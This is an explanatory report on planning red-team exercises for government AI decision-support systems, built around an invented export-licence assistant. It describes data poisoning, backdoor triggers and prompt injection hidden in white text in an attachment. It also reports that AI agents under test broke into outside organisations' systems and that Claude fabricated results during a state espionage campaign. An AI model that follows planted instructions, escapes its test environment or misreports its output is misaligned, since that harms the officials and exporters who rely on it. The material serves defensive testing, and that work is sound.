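# Red-team and blue-team exercises for government AI systems that state attackers may target

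## What a red-team and blue-team exercise is, and what it tests in a government AI system

A red-team and blue-team exercise is a planned attack on an organisation's own systems, in which a red team plays a chosen adversary and a blue team defends. The organisation learns what a real attacker could achieve and whether its staff would notice in time. Armed forces have played such contests on tabletops since the early nineteenth century, and specialists have attacked computers with the owners' permission since the 1960s. Public authorities now have a newer kind of system to test, decision-support software, which ranks cases, summarises evidence, predicts outcomes or recommends an action, while an official makes the decision.

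*Red team exercise*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a simulated attack under real-world conditions that aims to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A licensing office's mission is to issue the right licences, so an exercise there has to go beyond breaking into a server and test whether the attack can make the office issue the wrong ones.

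The red team, sometimes helped by AI agents, attacks the system with its owner's permission, as the chosen adversary would. The blue team runs and defends the system, and must notice the attack, contain it and recover. NIST's *blue team* definition adds conditions that a hurried organiser might skip: the defence must last for a significant period, in a representative operational setting, under rules monitored by a neutral group. This group is the control team, which many practitioners call the white team. It has full knowledge of the exercise, sets the rules, can stop the exercise and scores it. Under NIST's *white team* definition, it also draws the lessons afterwards. The definition includes a narrower use of the name, for the few people who know in advance about an unannounced attack.

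NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* also uses "blue team" for visiting specialists who look for weaknesses in a customer's network and recommend fixes, often before any red team arrives. This work is useful, but it doesn't include defending the network against an attack.

After the contest, the red and blue teams can repeat the attacks together so that the defenders see what they missed. Practitioners usually call this purple teaming, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes as collaboration between red and blue teams to find vulnerabilities and improve the response.

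### From war games to AI

The colours come from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force funded, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

In the mid-1950s two RAND divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game", which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares using RAND's archives. The mathematicians' version simplified politics heavily, and its players used nuclear weapons several times. The social scientists' version was freer and more realistic, and nobody in it launched a nuclear weapon. One of the social scientists, W.P. Davison, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility". The article attributes this restraint to the game's realism.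 But the two games had different players as well as different rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of realism from the effect of the players. It is still a reason to worry that officials who know an exercise's case files are fake may not decide as they would in their normal work.

Attacks on computers followed when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) report in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that RAND staff, working on the government's behalf, tried to get round the security controls of early systems. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the US Air Force that "tiger teams" attempting this had always succeeded. The panel thought patching the holes was expensive and probably futile, and proposed building systems around a small core of security software instead. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National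 Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, with pioneering red teams in the 1980s, though tiger teams had evidently done much the same work a decade or more earlier.

In Eligible Receiver 97, a US exercise held in June 1997, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to push the US government into changing its policies towards them, and a blue team from several agencies recommended responses. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the exercise using declassified documents. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools from the internet, the red team seriously degraded military command and control. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used about 30% of what it had, though this is the attackers' own estimate. A Marine general's notes on the exercise also describe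 a weakness that no network scan would find. Staff had trouble telling crime from a directed attack, so they could not easily decide whether the military or law enforcement should respond.

The idea of an AI red team was already several years old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but few people in AI without a military or cyber-security background knew of red-teaming, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The term has since spread widely, and its meaning has become loose. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) says many people now use "AI red team" to mean a group that tries to make a language model produce unwanted output. The paper came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants, from universities, government and companies, acknowledged that the field had no best practices for this kind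 of testing.

### What separates it from other tests

Several more limited activities share the name or resemble this kind of exercise. Readers can distinguish most of them by asking whether anyone defends during the test, whether the attacker imitates a specific adversary, and whether the target is the system that officials use.

| Activity | Live defender | Named adversary | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
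| Red-team and blue-team exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a faithful copy |
| Penetration test | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Benchmark | No | No | Usually the model alone |
| Tabletop discussion | Only in conversation | Often | No |
| Public model-testing event | No | No | Usually the model alone |

A penetration test looks for ways into a system and lists them. It may find the same weakness that a red team would use, but it tells the owner little about how long an intruder could stay in the system unnoticed. A benchmark runs a fixed set of questions or attacks on a model and counts the results. This makes it easy to repeat and good for comparing versions, but it does not adapt when a defence works, as a human attacker would.

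Eligible Receiver 97 combined a tabletop discussion, in which people talk through what they would do, with a real break-in. Only the break-in could test whether defenders would catch an intruder. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the red team broke into the computers of US Pacific Command, while the attack on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities was a tabletop game that set the scene.

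Public red-teaming events let more people test a system but have no blue team defending it. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON, in partnership with the White House, invited visitors to attack language models with prompts. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts consider such prompt hacking closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red-teaming. The following year's event, described in CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), was more procedural and tried to simulate a realistic model evaluation, but it still tested a language model.

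Like all of these, a full exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so CSET treats any result as a snapshot under specific conditions. The result may no longer hold when the model, its safeguards or the testers change.

### The chain from data to decision

A decision-support system is longer than its model. It runs roughly like this:

data sources → document retrieval → model → interface → official → decision

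A hypothetical assistant screens export-licence applications. Its data sources are past licence decisions, company registers and lists of sanctioned firms. When an application arrives, a retrieval step fetches its attachments and similar past cases. A language model summarises them and produces a risk score. The interface shows the summary and score to a licensing officer, who approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a specialist.

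*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Sorting them by link is cruder, but it shows defenders where to look.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a model's output by tampering with the data the model learns from or the documents it looks up. Vassilev and colleagues define the term by control over training data alone, but the wider sense suits a system with retrieval, because an attacker can slip a false record into the document store without access to training. One form plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In the invented office, the pattern might be the name of one freight forwarder, whose shipments would then always score as low risk. In slides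 for a NIST presentation, Vassilev wrote that poisoning about 0.001% of the data is enough to induce failures.

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as an instruction. It usually enters through document retrieval. An applicant to the invented office could attach a product sheet containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, for the assistant to describe the goods as farm pumps. Specialists call this indirect injection because the text arrives through a document that the attacker controls. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user of the system, which here would require an insider or a stolen login.

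In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker needs no hidden instruction and no access to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The invented applicant might reword the specification of a machine tool, keeping every statement true, until the risk score drops below the threshold for referral.

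In model or data theft, an attacker tries to steal the contents of the model and its document store, often through the interface. With enough queries, the attacker may be able to build a working imitation of the model or extract text from its training data. The data is valuable in itself because licence files hold commercial secrets. A copy of the model may be more valuable to a patient attacker, who can practise evading it in private before submitting an application.

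The index of attacks in Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for the last two links, the official and the decision, which matter most to someone who wants a licence.

### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Testing a model by itself can make the whole system look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose the invented assistant's model flags every planted instruction as suspicious when a red team tests it alone. In daily use, the interface might cut each summary to three lines and lose the warning. Alternatively, the model might follow the planted text, but the officer might check the buyer against a separate sanctions list and refuse the licence. The office would also learn nothing about its alarms from testing the model alone, because no blue team would take part.

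*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that components that are safe individually can interact to make a system vulnerable, and that a system with insecure components can still be secure if the controls around them hold. It also proposes that AI red-teaming become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the AI or in ordinary software. Cyber teams already have methods for imitating particular attackers, formal rules of engagement (the signed terms that set what a red team may attack and how), mature tools, and channels for reporting flaws. Building all of these again for AI would be slower and more expensive.

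As evidence, Sinha and colleagues chart the results of an earlier review of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting the conventional software around the model. Published papers are a poor guide to what working teams do, especially in government, where much of the work is secret, but secrecy alone is unlikely to explain such a clear split.

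Opponents of the merger argue that AI is fundamentally different from software. They want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, and fear that merging it with cyber security will impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ, an attacker goes through both. This is a good argument against testing them separately, but it does less to settle the worry about structure, because Sinha and colleagues also concede that AI failures are opaque, hard to predict and sometimes impossible to patch.

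Majumdar and colleagues start from an older, broader idea of red-teaming, as a critical-thinking exercise that questions a plan before anyone builds it. They argue that AI red teams look for flaws in models and overlook the people, incentives and procedures around them. They propose working at a micro level, which covers the model, and a macro level, which follows the system through seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. A further "meta" level covers risks that arise only when the technical parts, the organisation and its surroundings interact. In the invented office, somebody would have to ask whether a risk score helps a licensing officer think or replaces the officer's thinking, which testers might never ask if they only attacked the finished software.

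Both papers argue, most importantly, that the target should be the system, and that AI testers should borrow cyber security's rules of engagement and reporting practices. They disagree about the adversary. Sinha and colleagues treat imitating a real attacker as the defining feature of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues object to making it strictly adversarial, and they concede that cyber practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Neither paper tests its proposal against an alternative, so the choice between them rests on argument. For an authority worried about a hostile state, Sinha and colleagues' definition seems the better fit, because the exercise needs someone to imitate. Majumdar and colleagues' sociotechnical critique is still useful because it adds officials' habits and office procedures to what the red team tests.

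A state attacker has the patience and means to work several routes at once. It can spend months planting false company records while also building a relationship with a clerk and probing the login page for weaknesses. It may also want a wrong decision that nobody notices, such as a single licence for a front company, and an exercise that checks only for outages and stolen files would miss that.

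## Choosing the system to test and the state attacker to imitate

A hostile state usually starts with something it wants, such as a controlled machine, a visa for an agent or early warning of sanctions, then looks for the office that can provide it. An authority can choose what to test in the same way, by starting with the decisions it makes and then identifying the software behind them. An inventory of AI products is a poorer place to start because it doesn't show what an outsider might want from the authority.

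### Ranking the systems

Banks already choose their targets this way under TIBER-EU, a European scheme for testing financial firms with realistic attacks on their live systems. Under the European Central Bank's guide, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a bank names its critical or important functions, usually ten at most, and lists the systems that support each one. If it leaves a critical function out of the test, it has to explain why. The definition of these functions covers "defective" performance as well as a complete stop. That suits decision-support software, which can give wrong answers while every server runs normally.

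The ECB's method has no scale for comparing AI systems. As a rule of thumb, an authority could score each system from 1 to 3 on four questions:

- What does a wrong decision cost? A 1 is an inconvenience that the office can put right in days. A 3 is serious harm that it cannot undo.
- Who gains from it? A 1 means nobody in particular, a 2 means companies or criminals, and a 3 means a foreign state with a known interest in the result.
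- How much outside material does the system read? A 1 means only the office's own records, a 2 means short fields that outsiders fill in, and a 3 means whole documents or web pages that outsiders write.
- How hard is it for an official to overrule the system? A 1 means officials see the evidence and often disagree. A 3 means they never see the cases that the system sets aside.

The first two questions are about motive and the last two about opportunity. An attack needs both, so it makes sense to add within each pair and multiply the two sums. This gives a score between 4 and 36. For three systems in the invented licensing office, the results might look like this:

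| Invented system | Cost | Who gains | Outside material | Hard to overrule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Selector of licence holders for inspection | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Chatbot for public enquiries | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The chatbot ranks last, although it is the easiest of the three to attack and a public hacking event would probably pick it. The inspection selector takes no outside input, but it still scores 20 because a front company would want to stay off the list and no inspector reviews the firms the selector leaves out.

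These scores are too coarse to decide between systems only a few points apart. The people who run those systems and the people who know the threat should discuss which to choose. The office should also check managers' answers to the last question against records of how often staff overrule the software, since most managers will say that their staff can always do so. A low rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that officers have stopped reading the files, and it takes an attack, or at least some planted errors, to find out which.

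### From an intelligence report to an attack scenario

Once the authority has picked a system, it needs to choose an attacker to imitate. The financial sector uses threat-intelligence-led testing, in which researchers first work out who would attack the organisation, why and how, and the red team then plays that attacker. The UK has done this since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide to the scheme, uses the term "golden thread" for the link from each test to a threat against the firm's activities and to the damage that a successful attack could do to the wider economy. GBEST applies the same approach to UK government departments, though much less information about it is public.

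TIBER-EU requires the bank to hire an outside intelligence provider, which begins with the list of critical functions and a set of "flags", which are concrete objectives for the red team, such as altering the data in a named payment system. The bank tells the provider about its business, its suppliers, and any clients who might interest a foreign intelligence service. The provider also searches, as an attacker would, for leaked passwords, lookalike web domains, vulnerable software and careless posts by staff. It must do this without alerting the blue team.

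Next, under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider ranks possible attackers by intent and capability. It must give evidence for why each would target these functions and explain why it left out other kinds of attacker. The ECB's example is a made-up state group that has disrupted infrastructure across Europe for years. The group knocks out a payment processor in a neighbouring country for two weeks, and its government then orders it to look for a way into European payment firms in case tensions get worse. Past behaviour, a recent success and a political motive all suggest that the group would attack these firms, which is a much stronger basis for a test than knowing only that its country is hostile and good at hacking.

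The provider then matches each attacker to functions and motives. In another of the ECB's examples, criminal groups want money from all three of the bank's functions. A state group wants confidential information from asset management and personal data for monitoring opponents, and its entry under payments is blank. An authority could fill in the same grid for its AI systems. Blank entries would be useful there too, because they would keep planners from assuming that a hostile state wants everything.

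The provider then takes the attacker's methods from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. It drafts generally at least six scenarios, and the bank's control team chooses three or more. Together, the chosen scenarios must include an attack on availability (the service stops), one on integrity (the data becomes wrong) and one on confidentiality (secrets leak). The red team can depart from a scenario when a route is blocked, as a real attacker would.

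The ECB allows only one of the chosen scenarios to be a "scenario X", which is based on a forecast instead of an observed threat. It tells providers not to base the others on historical data alone, since attackers change their methods.

Both schemes are in active use. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced that the Eurosystem had revised TIBER-EU to match the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November, ECB supervisory guidance (2025) still referred banks to the January framework. The CBEST guide dates from 2024, and the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws lessons from recent assessments. AI is not mentioned in the TIBER-EU framework, its guidance on intelligence reports, or the Bank of England's description of CBEST's roles and phases.

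A public authority can still use TIBER-EU, because the ECB designed it to work in any sector. The authority would have to add techniques for attacking AI from a source such as NIST's catalogue. It would also have to define the flags, which are the testers' targets, as decisions, since an attacker can get a licence wrongly approved without altering any record in the office's database.

### What states are known to have done

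Evidence is growing that states use AI to attack ordinary computers, but there is much less evidence that they attack other people's AI systems. An intelligence report on an AI system has to separate the two, because a planner who treats them as the same will overstate the threat to a licensing assistant.

The best-known case of a state using AI is a spying campaign by a group that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also fabricated some results, so the operators had to check its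 output. All of this comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used its product but also has a commercial interest in how people understand the case.

Later reports describe similar uses. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers research which found that attackers had used AI to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. In November 2026 Google reported that an intruder had used an AI hacking tool in the US aerospace sector. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. A red team imitating such groups should therefore have its own AI agents. But these reports contain little about whether a state would try to mislead an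 authority's decision-support system.

GTG-1002 comes closest to combining the two. Its operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, so a state group did deceive an AI system. But the system was a commercial tool that the group was using itself, and the group deceived it to get work done, not to change what it told somebody else.

The main documented attempt to do that concerns propaganda. A pro-Kremlin network of websites known as Pravda publishes millions of articles a year, which few people read. Some researchers think the articles are meant to reach AI models, either through training data or through chatbots' web searches. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on fifteen false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Its test included leading questions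 and prompts that imitated a malicious user, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see the stories.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found much less. About 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated the disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and that the results did not show successful manipulation. The two tests used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither test can establish what the network's owners intended.

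For a licensing office, the second explanation is at least as worrying. Reliable sources have typically published almost nothing about a small trading company in a distant country. A state that wanted to shape what an assistant found about such a company would not need millions of articles, because a few dozen consistent pages and register entries might be most of what exists.

Both tests covered public chatbots rather than software that officials use to make decisions. The public record may be thin because states have not tried to attack such software, because they tried and failed, because a successful attack leaves behind an approved application that looks like any other, or because victims have good reasons to keep quiet. Planners can't tell which explanation is right, so they should state which parts of a scenario rest on evidence. A scenario built entirely on unseen attacks would take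 the only place for a scenario X under the ECB's rules. A safer design gives one new method to an adversary whose aim and habits are documented, so that only the method is a forecast.

### How strong the attacker is

State attackers range from a contractor making little effort to an intelligence service running its most important operation of the decade. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of how to stop thieves copying advanced AI models, defines five operational capacity levels by the resources behind a single operation.

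| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state service, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The levels also differ in what the attacker has before the operation starts. At level 4 it can use state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. At level 5 it also has infrastructure and access built up over decades, and skills years ahead of what is publicly known.

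A red team of five to ten people working for about three months has roughly the resources of a level 3 attacker. An authority that hires such a team and then announces that it has withstood a state attack overstates the result. Red teams also face legal restrictions. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and no ethical limits, while its model contracts forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail staff. An ordinary red team cannot spend two years recruiting a clerk, tap a supplier's phone calls or use a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

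A small red team can often start with what a state attacker's efforts would have produced. The control team can give it a working login, as if a spy had bought one, or a copy of the model, as if a thief had stolen it. TIBER-EU calls such help a "leg-up". This lets the red team test what happens after a level-5 break-in, which is usually the more useful thing to learn. It doesn't test how hard the break-in would have been or whether anyone would have noticed it.

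The scale dates from before GTG-1002, and if AI can do most of the tactical work in a campaign, ten people can now do more than the table implies. It also measures how hard it is to steal a well-guarded model, whereas some attacks on decision-support systems cost very little. An amateur can hide an instruction in a product sheet for nothing. A state can pay for the cover story around the sheet, such as a company with real premises, real customers and a few years of honest trade. The exercise's paperwork should therefore record the level of the attacker being imitated, the level the red team can reach itself, and the leg-ups that bridge the gap.

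### What the red team has at the start

How much access the red team gets is a separate choice from how strong an attacker it imitates, and it changes what the result means. The strictest published rule comes from SABER, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, to test AI in military vehicles and drones. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) rules out giving attackers access in advance, including database credentials, backdoors already installed on sensors, and model weights (the internal parameters that determine a model's output).

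DARPA's reason is that in most earlier research, experimenters typically had full control of the input and unrestricted access to the model, and they did not address how an enemy would get either. Their results are therefore an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, and DARPA considers it an open question whether real attacks come close. A poisoned record, for example, has no effect unless the system's owner trains on it. When a bidder asked for a guarantee that the defenders would train on such records, DARPA declined in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), but promised tests of poisoned data pipelines.

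The same answers soften the rule about access. Red teams will receive general information about the system, and the exercises will compare four levels of access, called hidden-box, black-box, grey-box and white-box. Language models are outside the programme, so its results will not transfer directly to a licensing assistant. The levels do transfer, and in the invented office they could mean the following:

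| Access level | What the red team has | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-box | Public information and the office's final decisions | An outsider could do it |
| Black-box | A login that shows the assistant's output | A user, or someone with a stolen login, could do it |
| Grey-box | Some inside knowledge, such as the list of data sources | A leak or a talkative employee would be enough |
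| White-box | The model's parameters and full design | The weakness exists, and someone with a stolen copy could find it |

The office learns most when the weakest attackers, at the top of the table, succeed or the strongest, at the bottom, fail. If outsiders with no help obtain a licence, the office has an urgent problem. If they fail, they may have run out of time, a limit a state would not face. If attackers who can read the model's every parameter cannot get a bad application through, the office has a much better reason for confidence, at least against the methods they tried.

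Unlike DARPA, the ECB leans towards giving testers more relevant information. In its experience, banks learn more from a test this way, provided that an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and fewer ethical constraints. The Bank of England similarly values scenarios that begin with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, because firms tend to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network and may have fewer inside it.

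The two approaches serve different purposes. DARPA wants to know whether an attack would work in the field, so its test has to account for the effort of gaining access. A bank has expensive testers for only a few months and doesn't want them to spend all that time trying to get in. A licensing office can partly serve both purposes by starting the red team with public information and setting a deadline for each stage. If the team misses a deadline, the control team gives it the next level of access and records exactly what it provided. The ECB sensibly adds that a leg-up should never involve switching off a security control or handing over the flag itself. In the licensing office, that would rule out helping the red team by asking an officer to approve the application.

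### The export-licence scenario

The invented assistant scores each application, looks up the companies involved and drafts a recommendation. High-risk cases go to a specialist, and low-risk cases go to a licensing officer, who has about fifteen minutes for each. The office's planners have ranked the assistant first for testing, and their intelligence report names an invented state, Country X, which has previously used front companies to buy controlled goods. The planners write the following scenario.

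Country X needs six precision machine tools to make missile parts, and no supplier can legally ship them there. Its procurement service gives the job a year, a hundred people and a budget of several million dollars, which puts it at level 4 on RAND's scale. The service buys a small engineering firm in a third country, keeps the firm's real customers, and has it order harmless goods until the office's own records show a reliable buyer. It also adds matching entries to trade directories and a company register, so a search for the firm finds only the history the service wrote. The firm then applies for the machine tools. The application describes them accurately but plays down their precision, and one attachment contains a hidden instruction to recommend approval. The service wants the assistant to rank the application as low risk and the officer to sign it within the usual fifteen minutes.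 It does not want to crash anything, and it will count the operation as a failure if anyone reopens the file before the machines have shipped.

The main flag is an officer's approval of the test application, and a low risk score alone does not count. To cover the other two kinds of harm that the ECB requires, the planners add two scenarios. In one, Country X steals the scoring rules so that it can rehearse. In the other, it floods the assistant with enormous attachments just before a deadline, so that tired officers work through the backlog without the assistant.

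The red team has six people and three months, too little time to build a year of honest trade, so the control team plants the firm's past orders in the test copy of the records and logs this as a leg-up. For everything else, the red team starts with hidden-box access. It has to write the web pages, the product description and the hidden instruction itself, without knowing which sources the assistant consults or how it weighs them.

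## Teams, permissions and a contained test environment

The invented office has a scenario, and its red team will have six people and three months. Before the first attack, the office has to choose those people, get permission from everyone whose systems they might touch, and build a contained environment for them to work in. Several AI companies got parts of this wrong in 2026, and the AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

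### Who belongs on each team

Country X's plan relies on computer intrusion, manipulation of a model and the little time an officer has for each file. Few people are experts in all three. Security testers know how to get into a network, move around it and leave it as they found it, but they may not know why models fail. Sinha and colleagues point out that an ordinary security flaw tends to come from one isolated mistake, such as a wrongly set permission. A model, however, can fail because of a few pieces of data whose effect appears much later.

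A model may also answer the same input differently on different runs, so the team needs someone who knows to try an attack many times, perhaps fifty, and report how often it works. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* overstates the problem when it concludes that standard methods can't produce a repeatable attack on a model.

Neither kind of specialist is likely to know how a licensing officer reviews a file. Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult experts in the relevant harm, such as chemists if the concern is AI-assisted weapons. The invented office needs a former licensing officer, ideally one who remembers which applications colleagues used to approve with little scrutiny.

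| Invented team | Members | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Leader, two security testers, two machine-learning specialists, former licensing officer | To attack the software, the model and the officers' habits |
| Blue | Assistant's administrator, security analyst, licensing officers, their supervisor | They would be on duty in a real attack |
| Control | Head of licensing, security manager, lawyer, independent machine-learning specialist, scorekeeper | To give permission, judge danger, stop the exercise and record it |

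The blue team should include the licensing officers, even if nobody tells them when the attack starts, because they have the last chance to catch it. Planners can easily forget them because officers don't usually think of themselves as defenders. Managers should promise in writing that no result will go into anyone's personnel file. Otherwise, officers who hear a rumour about the exercise may refuse any unusual application for three months, which would harm genuine exporters.

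### An internal or a hired red team

Internal testers know the system, often have security clearance already and can test it again next quarter. But they may share the builders' assumptions, and it is hard for them to write a damning report about a system their own director bought. Outside testers are freer to criticise, but they need time to learn how the office works and may wait months for clearance.

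Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses outside firms because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and provide independent assessments. The report also describes how a misunderstanding with one of these firms, Irregular, left a test connected to the internet. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The firm replied that these were not "sandbox escapes", meaning break-outs from a sealed environment, and that it had no open issues. Because there are so few specialist firms, one firm's mistake can affect several customers, including several ministries of the same government if they all hire the same testers.

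An authority may not have enough expertise to do the work itself. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is only indirect evidence, because the division helps to teach guidelines and doesn't attack systems, but a licensing office is unlikely to find recruiting easier than the Pentagon does.

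A mixed team is usually the best choice. DARPA plans to draw SABER's red team from military operators, government bodies, companies and research centres. The invented office could hire the security and machine-learning specialists and borrow the former licensing officer from another department. The red team should report to the control team and include nobody who built or bought the assistant. Testers without clearance can start on a copy that contains only invented cases.

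### Rules of engagement, clause by clause

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the rules should start by naming the official who is giving permission and the legal power that lets them give it. The head of licensing can probably authorise an attack on the assistant, but attacks on the ministry's shared email or the customs database that the assistant reads need signatures from the owners of those systems.

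The target list identifies each system by version and network address, and everything else is out of bounds. It also specifies whether the red team may deceive staff, which channels it may use to do so, and whom it must leave alone.

Forbidden effects should include those caused by accident. Under the NSA's (2016) rules for a contest between red and blue teams, any red-team activity that degraded a defender's system, "whether deliberately or inadvertently", counted as a denial-of-service attack. The licensing office might forbid any change to a real applicant's result, any deletion of records and any delay of more than an hour to the real queue.

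The files also contain personal data, such as passport numbers and bank details. The red team can prove that it reached the files by opening a dummy record that the control team has planted there. If testers come across real personal data, they stop, tell the control team and record only that they had access.

Anyone should be able to give the stop signal, including a blue-team member who suspects that a real attack has begun. The signal can be a code word and a telephone number that somebody always answers. The blue team also needs a way to ask whether an alarm is part of the exercise. In the US military, red teams work with "trusted agents", people inside the organisation who know about the test and can tell it from a real intrusion. The agents sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal the targets or when the attack starts and ends.

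If the office rents its model, it also needs the AI vendor's consent, which is easy to overlook, because the office's own permission to attack doesn't bind the company that runs the model. The vendor's terms of use may forbid such tests, and its abuse monitoring may suspend the account halfway through. If the red team wants to use AI agents as attackers, it needs separate consent, perhaps from another vendor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's generally released models have safeguards to block malware development and exploit writing, and that selected testers get versions with reduced safeguards.

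It is easier to get this consent before buying the service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires US defence bodies to write realistic attack tests into their cloud contracts, along with licences for security work and the boundaries of the system that work covers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that requires companies supplying AI services for writing the department's proprietary software to allow audits and to promise not to train public or outside models on government data or prompts. A licensing office would benefit from the same promise, because a vendor that trained its model on the red team's attacks could make it look stronger in a retest than it would be against new attacks.

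Other third parties include cloud hosts, email providers and the websites that the assistant reads. The red team can't put Country X's false entries in real trade directories or company registers, so the control team builds imitations of them inside the test environment. It first checks that no real business or web domain has the front company's name.

The last clause covers classified findings. A hired tester may discover a way to get missile parts past the government, so the office should decide before testing starts whether the tester is allowed to know such things. The rules should also set a classification for findings, name who can raise it and specify where notes and recordings will be kept. The vendor will need to know about flaws in its model, so the office should plan to write a version of the findings that it can share with the vendor.

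### How the Pentagon certifies red teams

The US Defense Department certifies a red team's competence separately from authorising its attacks. Under the department's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the NSA certifies that a team can imitate an adversary with minimal risk to the department's networks. US Cyber Command then accredits the team to work across those networks. Even then, the team needs authorisation for each event from the official responsible for the system it will attack.

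The purpose of an attack determines how many people know about it. A red team testing a system that the department is still buying can work openly with the system's owners. On a live network, only the trusted agents know what the red team is doing. In a training exercise, the red team plays the enemy under a control group, at a pace that suits the trainees.

After the exercise, the organisation resets its network and destroys any technical notes that list the red team's addresses and signatures. Otherwise, the blue team could recognise the next red team by its address and learn nothing about spotting a real intruder.

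Certification does not guarantee that anyone will act on a red team's results. A 2012 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General found faults in the certification process. It also found that red teams did not report their results effectively and that the organisations they tested did not effectively fix the weaknesses. In September 2019, the office counted ten accredited teams.

Existing arrangements for red-team exercises were not designed for AI. In March 2025 DARPA told potential bidders that no organisation in the US Department of Defense had proper guidelines to "certify, accredit and employ" AI red teams. It also said these teams lacked suitable testing grounds and adequate tools for operational tests. DARPA was promoting a programme to fill these gaps, so it had a reason to describe them starkly.

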